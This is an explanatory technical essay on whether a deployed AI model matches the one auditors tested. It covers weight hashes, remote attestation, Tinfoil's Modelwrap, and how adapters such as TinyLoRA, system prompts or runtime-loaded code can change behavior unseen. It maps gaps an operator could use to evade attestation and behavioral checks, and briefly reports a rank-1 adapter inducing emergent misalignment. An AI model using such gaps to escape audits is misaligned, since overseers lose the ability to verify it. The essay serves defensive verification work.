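# Changing model behavior without modifying attested base weights

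## What a hash of frozen weights shows

An auditor who has tested an AI model usually wants to know, months later, whether the model in public use is the one they tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a common case. A developer gives an auditor access to a model before release, and the auditor certifies that it meets a safety standard. After the release, the auditor and the model's users need a way to check that the certificate still applies. The model's public name is a poor guide because companies routinely change the system behind a name without changing the name.

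A cryptographic hash can show whether a deployed model has the same weights as the tested one. Weights are the numbers that training produced, and developers store them in ordinary files. A hash function turns such a file into a short value that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes, so matching hashes mean that the two sets of weights are identical. The party that runs the model (the operator) can still change the model's behavior without changing the weight files or their hashes. It can attach a small trained add-on called an adapter, add numbers to the model's intermediate results, put instructions or documents ahead of the user's request, or alter the serving software.

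### Weights as one input among several

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Serving software turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers in a forward pass. Every layer multiplies the vectors by matrices of weights, and most layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay fixed throughout, so engineers call them frozen.

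Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running models on protected hardware, treats the forward pass as a long series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, on two kinds of parameter: the weights and the inputs. A change in either can change the result. So can a change in the operations themselves. In symbols:

*y* = *F*(*W*, *E*, *x*)

Here *y* is the output, *W* the base weights, *x* the user's request and *E* everything else that affects the output. *E* includes:

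- adapters and any vectors that the software adds during the forward pass
- the system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation
- documents that the software fetches from an outside store
- safety filters
- the settings that govern how the software picks among probable tokens
- the serving code and the hardware

*W* and *E* together make up the inference configuration. Most services pick tokens partly at random, so either *E* contains the random seed or *y* stands for a probability distribution over outputs. Ristea and Mavroudis list ten components that may affect a tested behavior, one of which is the weights.

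A matching weight hash shows only that *W* is unchanged. Suppose the auditor tested *F*(*W*, *E*₀, *x*) and the public now uses *F*(*W*, *E*₁, *x*). The hash is the same in both cases, but the outputs may differ. Take a toy model with a single weight, 2, whose forward pass multiplies the input by that weight. An input of 3 gives 6. If the operator's software first adds 1 to every input, the same request gives 8, although the weight file and its hash are unchanged.

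The hash is also a stricter test than is needed to check whether behavior has changed. Flipping the lowest-order bit of one weight among hundreds of billions changes the hash completely, although probably no user could detect the difference. Comparing two hashes shows whether two files are identical, but not how similar they are.

### How a verifier checks a remote machine

NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), the US government's specification for hash functions, includes SHA-256, which reduces a file of almost any size to a 256-bit hash. The standard calls its functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that has a given hash, or to find two different files that share a hash. The verifier, meaning whoever checks the operator's claims, begins by hashing the tested file and keeping the result as a reference value. The verifier relies mainly on the difficulty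 of finding two files with the same hash. If finding such a pair were feasible, a developer could prepare a well-behaved file for the test and another for release, and both would match the reference value.

A digital signature links files to a publisher, which a hash alone cannot do. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the signature covers a list of all the files in a release, with the hash of each. The list can include configuration files and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as well as the weights, so the signature may cover a small part of *E*. A successful check shows that the expected publisher released these files and that nobody has altered them since.

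Both checks require the file, which the auditor of a hosted model does not have. The deployed copy is on the operator's machine, and the operator may report the right hash while running something else. Better evidence has to come from a part of the machine that the operator does not control. One such part is a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor, sometimes a whole virtual machine, whose contents the hardware shields even from the host's operating system. The hardware hashes the software it loads into this region and signs the resulting hash, called a measurement, with a key derived from secrets inside the chip. The signed document is called an attestation.

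*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual terms for remote attestation. The machine being examined (the attester) sends evidence to a verifier, which appraises it against reference values. A relying party then uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. An auditor may be both verifier and relying party.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the procedure for AMD's server chips. A separate security processor builds up the measurement one page of memory at a time. For each page, it hashes together the measurement so far, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. Changing a byte or the loading order therefore changes the final value. The finished report is about a kilobyte long and has a 64-byte field that the software inside the environment can fill.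 A verifier can send a fresh random number, called a nonce, and check that it appears in this field, which guards against an operator replaying an old report.

The verifier then fetches AMD's certificates for the chip, confirms that they lead back to AMD's root key, and checks the signature on the report. These checks show only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, so the verifier finally compares the measurement and the security settings with the expected values.

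Attestation requires trusting the chip maker and whoever has physical possession of the machine. Asad and colleagues cite practical attacks that tamper with the connection between processor and memory, and a case in which researchers used firmware flaws to extract the root secret of first-generation chips, which was enough to forge reports. Attestation also depends on signature algorithms, such as the ECDSA P-384 algorithm used in AMD's reports. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

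### Four claims inside one question

Someone who asks "Is this the model I tested?" may be asking any of four questions, each of which requires different evidence: whether the weight file is unchanged, whether the server loaded that file, whether a particular output came from it, or whether the deployed system behaves as the tested one did.

For an unchanged file, a hash comparison is enough, and a signature adds the identity of the publisher.

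A valid attestation does not by itself show that the server loaded the file. According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement in a typical launch covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and its command line, a small startup file system and the processor's initial state. It leaves out whatever the machine reads from disk or network after it boots, which normally includes large weight files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend that the protected program be a generic loader with nothing specific to one model. The measurement is then the same for many models.

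The loader itself has to connect the attestation to the weights. It can hash the weights as it reads them, or check them piece by piece against a known value, and either stop on a mismatch or put the hash into the free field of the attestation report. An attestation of that loader then also identifies the weights.

A server could do all of this and still answer from some other model. To rule that out, the verifier has to know what the measured code does with the file after loading it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a measurement indicates good code only if it can be traced to audited source code that others can rebuild into the identical program.

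The evidence must also cover individual outputs, and a signature on an output is not enough by itself. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a trusted issuer signs the link between a client's request and the response. Guan states that the signature does not prove which weights produced the response, or that the operator added no hidden prompt. A signature is more informative when it is made inside the trusted execution environment and covers the weights' hash, the inputs, the system prompt and the output together, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

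No hash or signature directly establishes that a model's behavior is unchanged. Asad and colleagues write that a measurement is "identity, not behavior", and the hardware will report the measurement of a backdoored program as accurately as that of any other. An argument that behavior is unchanged needs both test results and evidence that the deployed configuration matches the tested one in *E* as well as in *W*.

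The auditor can also question the deployed system again and compare its answers with the earlier ones. Ristea and Mavroudis think this behavioral fingerprinting is useful for catching unintended drift. It is much weaker against an operator who recognizes the auditor's questions and can tune a changed system to give the earlier answers.

### When the weights are private

If a developer publishes its weights, a verifier can download them, compute the hash and run any test on the file. If the weights are private, the developer supplies the reference hash, and the verifier has no file to check it against. Imamura (2026) writes in *Attestable Audit* that the verifier can then confirm that "something with this digest [hash] is running" but has to trust the developer for everything else.

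A hash that stays the same month after month shows that the file has not changed in that time, but it gives no information about what the weights do. For example, a model trained to misbehave on a secret cue also keeps the same hash as long as its weights are frozen.

Evidence that the weights haven't changed helps the auditor only if the record starts at the test. If the auditor queries a model over the internet and the developer publishes a hash a week later, the auditor has only the developer's word that the hash belongs to the tested model. One remedy is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes for AI safety benchmarks, so that outsiders can check the results while the developer keeps the model private.

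Imamura's design has the same aim and a wider scope. An auditing program that anyone can inspect runs in the protected environment on a private artifact, which may be source code or model weights. The attestation ties the artifact's hash to the audit's settings and verdict. The prototype demonstrates the mechanism by running a security scanner on Python code, but it does not test a language model. Imamura notes that a developer could run many audits and show only the favorable ones, and advises people who rely on the verdicts to specify the audit settings themselves.

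### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis formalize the auditor's problem. Let *I* be a set of identifiers, such as model names, and *S* the set of possible system configurations. A resolution is a mapping *r* : *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥} that takes each identifier to the configuration it refers to, or to ⊥ if there is none. A context *C* is the range of observations over which someone wants to use the identifier, such as all requests from one country during one year. The resolution is stable for an identifier *i* over *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every observation *c* in *C*. They call this property referential stability.

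A safety claim about the system called *i*, for use in context *C*, is bound if the resolution is stable over *C* and *r*(*i*) is not ⊥, and unbound otherwise. The second condition excludes a name that consistently resolves to nothing.

An unbound claim may still be true. The auditor may have correctly found that some system refuses a class of dangerous requests, but nobody can later tell from the name which system that was. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore divide a safety claim into two assertions: that some configuration had the property when the auditor examined it, and that people who use the name in the given context reach that configuration.

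A weight hash is a good identifier for claims about the weights alone, such as how many there are. A claim about behavior concerns both *W* and *E*. If the operator changes *E* in a way that matters during the period the claim covers, the same weight hash matches two different configurations, and the claim is not bound to either one.

Ristea and Mavroudis see attestation as one way to fix this. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment and commits at startup to both the weights and the serving configuration. Any change then produces a different report, so stability holds by construction. They assume the provider sets up the environment correctly and does not control the whole attestation infrastructure.

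The argument also holds only if the report covers everything in *E* that can affect the tested behavior, and ordinary reports do not. If a report covers only the launch software and the weights, an operator can keep the system prompt in a file on disk, edit the file and restart the service without changing the measurement or the weight hash.

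## Tinfoil's Modelwrap: tying a running server to a weight hash

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers inside trusted execution environments, describes Modelwrap, a tool that extends an attestation to the weights. A customer who asks for an open-weight model by name normally cannot tell whether the provider is using the published weights or, for example, a quantized copy, in which the numbers are rounded to save memory.

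An ordinary attestation does not show which weights a server is running, because the server reads them from disk after the launch measurement. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap for applications and containers that start after launch. A provider's list of measured components can therefore leave it unclear whether the weights are measured. For example, Cohere's *Remote Attestation* lists the firmware, kernel, inference workload, container policy, and GPU firmware and driver, but has no separate entry for weights.

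Tinfoil's launch state includes both a hash of the weights and the code that will later check the weights against that hash.

### From a published model to a root hash

To pack a model with Modelwrap, a user specifies an exact version of a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Modelwrap downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums, arranges them in a fixed layout and writes them into a read-only disk image. Outsiders can confirm the result only if the same files always produce the same image, so Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the public code package, builds the image inside a container with fixed versions of its tools.

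Modelwrap then computes a Merkle tree over the image. A Merkle tree is a hierarchy of hashes that lets a computer check a small piece of a large file without reading the rest. Take a file of four blocks, with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, and let *H* be the hash function and ‖ mean joining two values end to end:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)  *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)  root = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

To check the third block, a computer hashes it, combines the result with *h*₄ and then with *h*₁₂, and compares the final value with the root. A change to any block changes the root.

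Modelwrap uses blocks of 4,096 bytes and SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes, so each block holds 128 hashes and the tree branches 128 ways instead of two. Tinfoil's example of 140 GB of weights takes up about 34 million blocks. Four levels of hashes reduce these to a single block, whose hash is the root hash.

The root hash covers everything in the image, which for a typical repository includes the tokenizer and the model's settings as well as the weights, so it differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of a weight file. It also depends on the model's name and version, because Modelwrap mixes a value derived from them into the hashing. Identical weights published under two names therefore have different root hashes. To compare hashes, a verifier has to rebuild the image, and Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives the command. If the weights are private, users can confirm only that the root hash stays the same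 over time.

### From the root hash to each disk read

The root hash has to become part of the launch measurement. In Tinfoil's original account, it goes on the kernel command line, which holds settings that the kernel receives at startup and is covered by the hardware's measurement. In Tinfoil's current architecture documentation, the root hash is in a configuration file called *tinfoil-config.yml*, and the command line contains the SHA-256 hash of that file. During startup, the machine hashes the configuration file on its disk and checks the result against the command line before attaching the disk image that holds the weights.

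From then on, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks every read from the image. Android has used it since 2013 to detect changes to its system software. When the inference server asks for some of the weights, dm-verity fetches the block, hashes it and checks the result up the tree to the root hash. The server receives the data if the hashes match and a read error if they don't. Tinfoil's inference server is vLLM, a widely used open-source program, which needs no modification because the kernel does the checking.

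Modelwrap ties later reads to the launch measurement even though the hardware never measures the weights. Suppose the operator wants to load an altered block while customers still see the expected measurement. If the operator changes the root hash to match the altered block, the configuration file changes, and so do the command line and the measurement. Removing the check changes the kernel or the startup software, which the hardware also measures. The remaining option is to find an altered block with the same hash as the original, which SHA-256 makes infeasible. Tampering with the on-disk description of the hash tree also doesn't help, because Modelwrap ignores it and derives the tree's size and position from values in the attested configuration.

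Before sending a request, Tinfoil's client software checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with one in a public, append-only log. It also confirms that its encrypted connection ends inside the attested environment.

Tinfoil tested Modelwrap on three models, and the figures are the company's own.

| Model | Size | Time to build the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
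| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The hash tree added about 0.8% to the size of each image. This matches the expected overhead for a tree that branches 128 ways, which is 1/128 + 1/128² + …, or 1/127, of the original size. Loading took about 80% longer on a fast solid-state drive when every block had to be read from the disk. This delay normally occurs once, when the server starts.

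Tinfoil reports no slowdown after the weights reach GPU memory, because dm-verity is no longer involved. For the same reason, dm-verity cannot detect changes to the weights in GPU memory. Protection there depends on the GPU's confidential-computing mode, which the machine checks at startup, and on the measured server code not changing the weights.

### Signing files and checking them once

The model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) also relies on file hashes, but the check happens at a single moment, typically after a user downloads a model. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs a model directory with one command and verifies it with another. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the verification command first checks that the signature is valid, then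 recomputes the file hashes and compares them with the signed ones.

Tinfoil objects that the files can change after the check. Its threat model includes a malicious hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines and controls their disks. The hypervisor could present the genuine files during verification and different ones when the server loads the model. A server could avoid this by copying all the files into protected memory, checking the copy and loading from it, but the copy might take up hundreds of gigabytes. With dm-verity, the kernel instead checks each block as it reads it from disk.

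The root hash does not replace the publisher's signature, because it will still match if an impostor uploaded the Hugging Face version that Modelwrap packed. An operator can use both by checking the signature before packing the files. Tinfoil uses Sigstore to sign the expected measurements of its releases.

### Changes that the root hash does not cover

Whether an addition to the base weights changes the root hash or the launch measurement depends mostly on where it enters the system. The table covers five kinds of addition, including steering vectors, which the software adds to the model's intermediate results, and trained prefixes, which are learned vectors placed before the user's input.

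| Addition | Root hash and launch measurement change if | Only the launch measurement changes if | Neither changes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | the operator merges it into the weights before packing | it is in the server's container image | the server loads it after launch |
| Steering vector | its file is in the packed directory | it is in the container image | existing server code accepts one after launch |
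| Trained prefix | its file is in the packed directory | it is in the container image | existing server code accepts one after launch |
| System prompt | it is in the template packed with the model | it is in the container image or the configuration file | it arrives with the request or in an unmeasured setting |
| Retrieved document | it is in the packed directory | it is in the container image | it comes from a writable disk, a website or the request |

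The changes in the last column are possible only if the measured code and settings allow them. According to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, the configuration file identifies each container image by its SHA-256 digest and sets the models, the processors and memory, the network rules, the web paths that outsiders can reach, and the command that starts the server. A verifier can read all of this because Tinfoil requires the file to be public.

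A few of these settings determine whether an adapter can be loaded into a running server. vLLM's documentation lists a web path for doing this, with a note that it "can alter model behavior". The path works only if the operator started the server with adapters enabled and set the environment variable VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING to true. Tinfoil's example configuration for vLLM does neither. It also leaves the path off the list of reachable paths, so outside requests to it return an error. Turning all of this on in the configuration file would change the launch measurement.

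A different configuration could let the operator switch adapter loading on or off without changing the launch measurement. The file can give an environment variable's value, which the measurement then covers, or only its name, in which case the value comes from settings that Tinfoil stores separately for each running instance. The operator would have this control if the file enabled adapters, exposed the loading path and listed the vLLM variable by name alone. A verifier who sees only the name should assume that the operator can set the variable either way. The operator could also supply a system prompt this way if the server's code reads it from such a variable.

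Steering vectors and trained prefixes depend more on the server's code. If the code can't accept them, the operator has to build a new container image, which has a new digest. If the code can already load them from a writable disk, the digest stays the same whichever ones are loaded. Telling these cases apart requires reading the code, but according to Tinfoil's *Overview*, customers can keep their images private, in which case the public sees only the digest. Tinfoil suggests that an outside auditor could review a private image and certify its digest.

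A system prompt can also come from outside the protected machine. If the user's device checks the attestation and encrypts the request, a server along the way cannot read it or add to it. But many chat applications send the user's message to the application company's server, which forwards it to the model. If that server does the encrypting, it can first add any instructions ahead of the message. The attestation will be valid and identical whether or not instructions were added.

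The network rules are the main settings that affect retrieved documents. According to Tinfoil's *Networking & routing*, containers have no internet access by default. An operator can permit named websites, and the launch measurement then covers the sites' names but not the pages they return. Documents can also come from an optional encrypted disk that keeps its data between restarts. The measurement does not cover the disk's contents, and encryption does not prevent the host from restoring an older copy, which could bring back a document the operator had deleted.

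One configuration setting can give a container administrative control of the whole protected machine, with remote login. An administrator could then alter almost anything running on the machine without affecting the launch measurement. Tinfoil's client software refuses to connect to machines in debug mode, but this setting does not turn on debug mode, so a machine that uses it should still pass attestation. The setting is visible in the public file, and a verifier who finds it there has little reason to trust that the launch state still describes the machine.

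Some services need to change after launch. Galanou and colleagues propose recording such changes instead of forbidding them. In their prototype for AMD's server chips, small monitoring programs inside the kernel log events that a verifier has asked about, such as configuration changes, and the system produces signed evidence of them on request. The launch measurement includes the monitoring programs, so a verifier can check that they are the expected ones.

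The operator can also publish a new configuration. Customers of Tinfoil's hosted models connect to a router, which runs in its own protected environment and checks the machines behind it. The router's measured code fixes which public repository holds each model's configuration, but the router accepts the latest signed release from that repository. Tinfoil could therefore release a configuration with different weights or a different system prompt without changing the router's measurement, and a customer who checked only that measurement would not notice. The new release would appear in the public log. The router also reports the release and expected measurement for every model it serves, and an auditor would have to compare these with the values recorded at the time of the test.

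## TinyLoRA: a behavior change stored in 26 bytes

An adapter that a server loads after launch can change a model's answers without changing Tinfoil's root hash or launch measurement. Adapters for large models usually take up megabytes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, however, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that takes up 26 bytes, six fewer than a SHA-256 hash. Its 13 numbers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test.

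### How a low-rank adapter works

Developers often adapt a finished model to a task by training it further, a process called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a second file as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. Where a layer used to compute *W*₀*x* from its input *x*, it now computes

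*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d*-by-*r* and *A* is *r*-by-*k*. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536. Training starts with *B* at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until the first update.

Here is a small case, with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix:

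*W*₀ = [1 0; 0 1]  *B* = [0; 1]  *A* = [1 0]  *x* = [1; 2]

*W*₀ is the identity matrix, so the base layer returns its input, (1, 2). *A* picks out the first component of *x*, which is 1, and *B* puts that value in the second position. So *BAx* is (0, 1), and the output moves from (1, 2) to (1, 3). A rank-one adapter like this always shifts the output along *B*, by an amount that depends on the input. Some trained adapters act much like a steering vector.

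The operator can keep the adapter in its own file and have the server add *BAx* during the forward pass. The file that holds *W*₀ does not change, so its hash stays the same. The operator can instead merge the adapter by computing *W*₀ + *BA* = [1 0; 1 1] and saving the result. The merged matrix also turns (1, 2) into (1, 3) and matches the separate version on every other input, apart from small rounding differences in a real model. But the merged file has a new hash, so the hash depends on how the operator stores the change.

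Merging can also happen in memory. Hu and colleagues point out that a server can switch tasks by subtracting *BA* from the merged weights and adding another adapter's product. If the server does this after loading the original file, the file's hash stays the same, and Tinfoil's disk checks do not detect the change.

### Many adapters over one base model

Keeping adapters separate saves storage. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 GB, including the base model, instead of 35 TB. Separate adapters also let one server process requests for different tasks together, which is difficult after it has merged an adapter into the weights.

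Serving software supports this directly. In vLLM, a user selects an adapter by putting its name in the request field that normally holds the model's name, and the server can process that request alongside others that use different adapters or the unmodified base model. The operator can also register an adapter that the server applies automatically whenever a request contains a chosen kind of input, such as audio, without the user naming it.

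The endpoint for loading adapters into a running server has an option to replace an adapter while keeping its name. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where training keeps producing new versions. It also means an auditor can't rely on an adapter's name to tell what is running, any more than on a model's public name.

A plug-in called a resolver can load adapters without a command from the operator. When a request names an adapter that the server does not have, the resolver looks for it in a local directory or in listed Hugging Face repositories and loads it if found. vLLM's documentation warns against loading adapters at runtime in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a similar feature in Dynamo, the company's system for spreading inference over many machines. Dynamo loads and unloads adapters without restarting its workers,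 and can fetch them from local files, cloud storage or Hugging Face.

A hash of the adapter file would identify the trained numbers but not their full effect. For instance, one vLLM setting restricts adapters to chosen matrices, so two servers can load the same file and give different answers.

### From millions of numbers to 13

Ordinary LoRA has a minimum size, because even at rank 1 every adapted matrix needs a full column and a full row. For Llama 3 8B, Morris and colleagues put the minimum at about 3 million numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, goes lower by building the update out of the frozen matrix itself:

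*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* come from the singular value decomposition of *W*, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength. Each pattern maps one input direction (a column of *V*) to one output direction (a column of *U*), scaled by its strength in Σ. TinyLoRA uses only the *r* strongest patterns. *P*₁ to *P*ᵤ are random *r* × *r* matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the coefficients *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ.

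If *r* is 1, each *P* is a single random number, and the update can only strengthen or weaken the matrix's strongest pattern. The main experiments used *r* = 2, which also lets the update mix two patterns, so an input that used to trigger one now partly triggers the other.

Matrices can also share coefficients. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the main experiment, has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in all. The number 13 probably comes from using one coefficient for every 16 matrices and rounding up.

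Morris and colleagues trained the coefficients on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, using the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward only if its answer matched the correct one exactly. GRPO compared each reward with the average for that problem and adjusted the coefficients to make the better solutions more likely. Training went through the 7,500 problems three times.

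| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. Morris and colleagues suggest that this takes more capacity because the model has to learn the wording of each solution as well as the parts that matter for the answer. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per solution, all of it about the answer.

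The size of the improvement depends on which baseline is right. In a second set of results, from training on harder problems, the untrained 7B model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raises that to 91.8%. In that set, 76.0% is the score of the smaller 3B model. Morris and colleagues took the second set's baselines from an earlier study, which may have used different prompts or scoring. With the higher baseline, the gain is less than 4 points rather than 15.

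The harder tests give better evidence that the adapter has an effect. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 13-number adapter raised the 7B model's score from 64.6% to 74.6%. The model's average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning all 7.6 billion weights, which raised the average to 55.2%.

### What the 26 bytes leave out

The 26 bytes have no effect without the base weights, the random matrices, the rule for sharing coefficients and a program that combines them. A short description can always specify a large change if the decoder holds the rest of the information. In the extreme case, a decoder that contained two complete models would need only one bit to choose between them.

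A server that already accepts LoRA adapters could load a TinyLoRA update with no change to its code. A verifier therefore can't rely on the launch measurement to reveal TinyLoRA, although the measurement would change if the operator added a special decoder. Morris and colleagues found that vLLM could not run TinyLoRA directly, and they generated text from merged weights. But the update is the product of a matrix with two columns and a matrix with two rows, so an operator can write it out as an ordinary rank-2 LoRA adapter, padding it with zeros if the server requires a higher rank. For a model of this size, the file would hold millions of numbers, although training adjusted only 13 parameters.

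Training may also draw out ability that the model already had. One theory from Morris and colleagues is that the weights already hold the knowledge needed for the problems, and training only has to change the style, for example by making solutions longer. The differences between model families are consistent with this theory. Llama 3 barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and needed about 500 to reach 85%, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training.

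Experiments with random changes also suggest that large models need little new information to improve on such tests. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a larger share of these changes improved the score on a given task. In one experiment, they tried 5,000 random changes, kept the best and let the resulting models vote on each answer. Across several models and tasks, this mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same training compute. They attribute the gains partly to better reasoning and partly to better formatting. Each change alters practically every weight, but a random seed and a noise level, which take a few bytes to store, fully determine it.

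In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced these gains, then got similar ones from a frozen model by adding a random bias to its logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. On most reasoning tasks, this did as well as changing all the weights, or better. They attribute the benefit to generating varied answers, selecting among them and voting.

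It makes little difference to a verifier whether an adapter teaches a skill or brings out one the model already has. An auditor who certified the model based on a score of 64.6% would have an outdated result either way. The distinction matters more for predicting how much small adapters can change a model's behavior, and Morris and colleagues caution that their evidence covers only mathematics.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, later widened the range of tasks by training TinyLoRA adapters for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They rounded each trained number to one of five levels, which takes about 2.3 bits per number. The adapted 4-billion-parameter model still reached 84% to 97% of the accuracy of a model with a much larger LoRA adapter.

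### Proving that an update is small

A verifier could respond by permitting only small adapters. This rule is hard to check when the weights are private, because the verifier cannot compare the two versions, and their hashes do not show how similar they are.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way around this. They let one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else (zero-knowledge). An honest prover must always succeed (completeness), and a prover with a false statement must almost always fail (soundness).

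Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, apply the idea to model updates. The provider of the base model publishes a commitment to *W*₀, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Whoever fine-tunes the model publishes a commitment to the new weights *W*\* and a proof that the difference Δ = *W*\* − *W*₀ obeys a rule set by the verifier. The rule can limit any of three quantities for each matrix:

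- the rank of Δ
- its norm, meaning the square root of the sum of all the squared changes
- its sparsity, meaning the number of weights that changed

For the rank proof, the prover encodes Δ as a polynomial in two variables, with the entry in row *i* and column *j* (counting from zero) as the coefficient of *X*ⁱ*Y*ʲ. The proof relies on the fact that if Δ has rank at most *r*, this polynomial is a sum of *r* products of the form *f*(*X*)*g*(*Y*). The adapter in the 2-by-2 example has a single nonzero entry, in row 1 and column 0, so its polynomial is *X*, which is the product of *f*(*X*) = *X* and *g*(*Y*) = 1.

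The prover commits to the polynomials for both sets of weights and to all factors *f* and *g*. The verifier picks a random point, the prover opens the commitments at that point only, and the verifier checks that the two sides agree. If the true rank is higher than claimed, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at very few points. For matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096, the chance that the verifier misses the difference is below 2⁻²⁴³.

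Shang and colleagues tested their system on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) after fine-tuning it with a rank-8 adapter. The combined proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the raw weight differences, and took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. The system accepted all 48 attention matrices under a rank-8 rule and rejected the update when they tightened the rule to rank 4. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so the timings are only a rough guide to the speed of a finished product.

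The norm proof is weaker than its stated guarantee. It gives each weight change a random plus or minus sign, adds up the results, and checks that the size of the total is below a threshold. The experiments repeated this check 40 times with fresh signs. But if the whole change is in a single weight, the total has the same size regardless of the signs. With the settings in the experiments, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 times the permitted norm. An operator could therefore change one weight by four times the permitted norm and pass every time, although the theorem states a limit of about 1.35 times. The tests of this attack spread the excess evenly over the matrix, so they did not reveal the problem.

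### Whether a small update limits behavior

A stricter norm check could probably fix that flaw. The larger problem is that a model's behavior can change a great deal even under limits on rank, sparsity or norm.

A limit on rank allows TinyLoRA, whose updates have rank 2 at most, but it also allows harmful changes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, attached a single rank-1 adapter to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained it on risky financial advice. The model then began to give harmful answers to harmless questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. The effect depended on details of the training data. The model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good advice, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when the good and bad answers had similar lengths. This sensitivity gives a verifier little protection, because an operator who wants the harmful behavior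 can choose the data. A limit on rank also doesn't limit the size of a change. Multiplying *B* by 1,000 in the 2-by-2 example leaves the rank at 1 and moves the output to (1, 1002).

Sparse changes can be just as powerful. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a handful of weights to zero in several models. In OLMo-1B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from about 61% to 27%, close to random guessing. Five models collapsed this way. In five others, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect, so a verifier cannot assume that every model has such critical weights or that they are the largest ones. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in OLMo-1B, out of more than a billion, raised accuracy on the same test to 64%.

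When the norm of a change is limited, its effect depends heavily on its direction. Tcheng and Zhu (2026) used TinyLoRA to make a simulated robot carry objects higher in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*. The robot's 7-billion-parameter model stayed frozen, and the adapters had between 8 and 384 trained numbers. An adapter with 256 numbers raised the carrying height by 120 mm or more on the two tasks used in training, and the robot completed 92% of its attempts. But on eight other tasks, its success rate fell from 96% to 24%.

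Tcheng and Zhu then scaled different adapters so that their updates had the same norm. By their fitted curve, a 384-number adapter trained with GRPO changed the carrying height about 3.6 times as much as a 32-number one. They trained each adapter only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A verifier who knew only the norm could not have told the two adapters apart.

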